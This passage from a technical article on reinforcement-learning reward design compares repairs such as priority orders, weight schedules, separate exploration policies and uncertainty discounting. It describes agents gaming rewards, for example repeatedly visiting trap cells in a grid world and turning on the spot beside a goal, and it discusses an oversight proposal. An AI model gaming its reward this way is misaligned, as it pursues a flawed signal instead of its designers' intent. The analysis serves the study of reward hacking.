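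Priority orders also pose a more practical problem for standard learners, which estimate returns from noisy samples. Two estimates are almost never exactly equal, so the second objective almost never affects the choice. Treating survival returns within 1 point as equal helps, but the comparisons can then be inconsistent. Returns of 50 and 50.8 count as equal, and so do 50.8 and 51.6, but 50 and 51.6 do not.

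A concave utility has no strict priorities, but gives each objective diminishing returns. One example is

$$U(\pi) = \sqrt{J_T(\pi)} + \sqrt{J_V(\pi)}$$

The careful gait scores 11.84 on this formula, compared with 11.34 for STAND, 11.29 for WALK and 10.27 for WANDER. A concave utility can therefore select a gait that no choice of weights would select. But if the designer allows random mixtures and applies the formula to their average returns, the roughly equal mix of WALK and STAND again beats the careful gait, with a score of 12.17.

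Algorithms such as Q-learning rely on rewards adding up, because they compute an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Square roots don't add up this way. If the formula applies to each episode's total, 7 more points of tracking add 2.65 for an agent that has none so far, but only 1 for an agent that already has 9. The best action then depends on both where the agent is and what it has already collected. A designer can include the running totals in the agent's observations, but the agent then has many more situations to learn about.

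If the formula applies to average returns instead, a learner can follow its slope, which amounts to using weights that change with the current returns. When the robot walks, survival gets 0.95 times the weight of tracking, which favours STAND. Once the robot stands still, the ratio drops to 0.13, which favours WALK. A learner that takes large steps can therefore alternate between walking and standing, as it can with a Lagrange multiplier.

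### Is one reward number enough?

These difficulties are part of a wider disagreement about whether a reward should be a single number. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that maximising a scalar reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Vamplew and colleagues quote them as saying that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard learning with several objectives as a special case. They give the example of an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles, which might learn to make tools, understand how pebbles form and persuade people to help.

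Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They also argue that natural intelligence works with several objectives. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but an animal pursues food, water, social contact and relief from pain. Because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait, they conclude that one signal could not combine the two.

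The biological argument is the weaker part of their case. Keramati and Gutkin's drive combines several needs into one number, and a strong need can dominate it when the animal's state requires it, so we can't conclude that an animal with several needs must learn from several rewards. On the other side, the pebble story is a thought experiment about what a very capable agent might learn, and it doesn't help a designer choose weights for a robot.

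A list of rewards has a clearer advantage when the designer's goals change. Suppose training at weights (1, 0.4, 0.5) produces a robot that wanders. Its separate returns of 10.1, 50.3 and 40.2 show poor tracking and high novelty, which can't be seen from its total of 50.3. If the designer has also kept the returns of WALK and STAND, they can easily calculate that lowering the novelty weight to 0.3 makes WALK best again. An agent that stored only totals would have to train again.

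In a 2023 summary, Vamplew and colleagues base a safety proposal on this advantage. An agent would learn the best policy for every possible trade-off between its objectives, then select one, possibly with user feedback. An overseer would review the outcome and the agent's explanation of its choice, and update the objectives or the trade-off. They also compare the pebble collector to Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that pursues a trivial goal at everyone's expense.

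The proposal depends on an overseer who notices the problem and on learning a very large set of policies. Separate rewards also don't fix a faulty measurement, such as the oracle detector in NetHack.

### Changing the weights during training

A designer can also search for a schedule of weights instead of choosing one by hand. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with evolutionary algorithms in DoorKey and KeyCorridor. The task reward always kept its full weight. Three extra terms rewarded the agent for any change in its position, direction or load, for visiting unfamiliar states, and for being near the goal.

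Each schedule had 15 adjustable numbers, five for each extra term. The search tried 12 schedules in each of 15 generations and trained a new agent for each one. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then trained ten agents on the best schedule from each search and measured their task return:

| Schedule | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Found by L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Found by DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Found by CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
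| Found by xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Equal, constant weights | 0 | 0 |
| Change, then novelty, then nearness | 0 | 0 |
| The same order reversed | 0 | 0.628 |

The improvements over the task reward are small. On DoorKey, the best schedule leads by 0.076, about one and a half standard errors. On KeyCorridor, the lead is 0.031, less than one standard error. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba ran no significance tests because ten runs might be too few.

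The schedules found by DE and L-SHADE failed on KeyCorridor, scoring zero in seven of ten runs. Each search had tested its schedules on a single random seed, so it could select one that happened to do well on that seed. The best score also never improved after the first generation, so evolution did no better than trying a dozen random schedules.

Equal weights may have failed because an agent can earn reward by turning on the spot beside the goal. The paper doesn't state the value of the weights. If each was 1, turning on the spot earns a little under 0.006 per step once novelty has faded, or about 0.6 in discounted total over a long episode. Reaching the goal quickly earns more, so scoring zero would be a learner failure. If each was 2, the total would be about 1.2 and turning on the spot would be the better policy, so scoring zero would be an optimum failure.

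All the evolved schedules began with novelty as the largest extra term, which supports using an exploration bonus early. But on DoorKey, novelty was also the largest extra term at the end of three of the four schedules. A schedule removes an optimum failure only if its final weights favour the right policy, and even then the agent may be unable to unlearn what it learned under the earlier weights.

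### Separate policies for exploring and deployment

A designer can also leave the exploration term out of the final objective by training two policies. The first explores and trains on the task reward plus a bonus. The designer deploys the second, which learns from the same experience but receives only the task reward. The bonus then can't change which policy is best for deployment, however large it is or however slowly it fades. Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization comes close to this, since its second policy trains on the task reward alone.

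This requires an algorithm that can learn from another policy's experience, such as Q-learning. PPO is designed to learn from its own policy's recent actions. The experience must also cover what the deployed policy will do. If the exploring robot mostly wanders slowly, the data will include very little fast walking, and estimates of how often the deployed policy would fall may be badly wrong.

Separation also works only for terms that the designer doesn't want in the final policy. The deployed robot must stay upright, so the designer still has to balance survival against tracking.

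### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another approach is to trust a reward less when there are signs that it may be wrong. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five estimates of each action's value and collects three simulated human ratings of its reward. With the settings used in the experiments, the agent chooses actions by the score

$$\frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h}$$

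where μ is the average value estimate, σ_m is the disagreement among the five estimates, and σ_h is the disagreement among the raters. An action with a value of 10 and a combined disagreement of 1 scores 5, so the agent prefers a well-understood action worth 6.

In a 10 × 10 grid, the goal gave a reward of 10, each visit to one of three traps gave 4, and each step subtracted 0.1. The traps were bad under the true objective. A standard agent visited them about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, and Singha's agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. Average reward also fell, from 166 to 1.2. Singha describes this drop as intentional, because the agent gives up the traps' reward.

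However, an agent that walked straight to the goal would earn about 8.2 per episode. Singha's agent earned far less than that even with its remaining trap visits, so it probably seldom reached the goal. Its true return of −4.0 on the smaller 6 × 6 grid also suggests this, because that is exactly what it would get by using all 40 steps without reaching the goal. Singha nevertheless reports that the agent learned to reach the goal on that grid.

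The test also favours the method. One simulated rater's noise was five times as large at the traps as elsewhere, so disagreement marked the places to avoid. Real raters could all agree on a wrong reward, and σ_h would not reveal the error. The five estimates also made training take two to three times as much computation.

The formula can also favor uncertain actions when penalties make values negative. Dividing a negative value by a number above 1 brings it closer to zero, so an uncertain action worth −10 can score −5 and beat a certain one worth −6. Singha's guarantees assume values that aren't negative. Another problem is that the formula could make the robot stand instead of walk. At weights (1, 0.4, 0), WALK scores 43.6 and STAND scores 41.8. Standing still is very predictable, so the formula would barely reduce its score, and a discount of just over 4% on WALK would make the robot prefer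 to stand.

### Which repair suits which failure?

A repair can change which policy is best, make a good policy easier to find, or do both. The entries below are judgements from the calculations and experiments above, since no study has compared all these repairs on one task:

| Repair | When the best policy is wrong | When training misses a good policy |
|---|---|---|
| Floor with a self-adjusting multiplier | Helps if the designer knows the right limit, but may produce a mixture of gaits | Can hurt if the survival weight rises before the robot can walk |
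| Barrier with gradually tightened limits | Helps if the designer knows the right limits | May help by being lenient with beginners |
| Multiplied terms | Stops one term from replacing another | Usually hurts, because early rewards are tiny |
| Priority order or concave utility | Can favour policies that no weights select | Usually hurts, because standard learners handle them poorly |
| Separate rewards | Shows which term is responsible and makes reweighting cheap | Helps with diagnosis more than with learning |
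| Weight schedule | Helps only if the final weights are right | Can help, but may suit only one seed or task |
| Separate exploring policy | Removes distortion by the exploration term only | Helps by finding rewards the other policy would miss |
| Uncertainty discounting | Helps where the reward's errors coincide with disagreement | Can hurt, because unfamiliar actions are uncertain |

The example of the robot at the door shows why the failure has to be diagnosed before choosing a repair. If the reward at the door is 200, adding a separate exploration policy may be enough, because the deployed policy can learn from the first successful visits. Standing still earns more if the reward is only 10, and the exploration policy would then only provide better evidence of that.

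Some repairs also replace one failure with the other. Stopping training early can prevent the robot from reaching a bad optimum, but it can also prevent it from finding a good one. Changing the reward can also fix a learner failure, as Metoyer's penalty on the reset button did.
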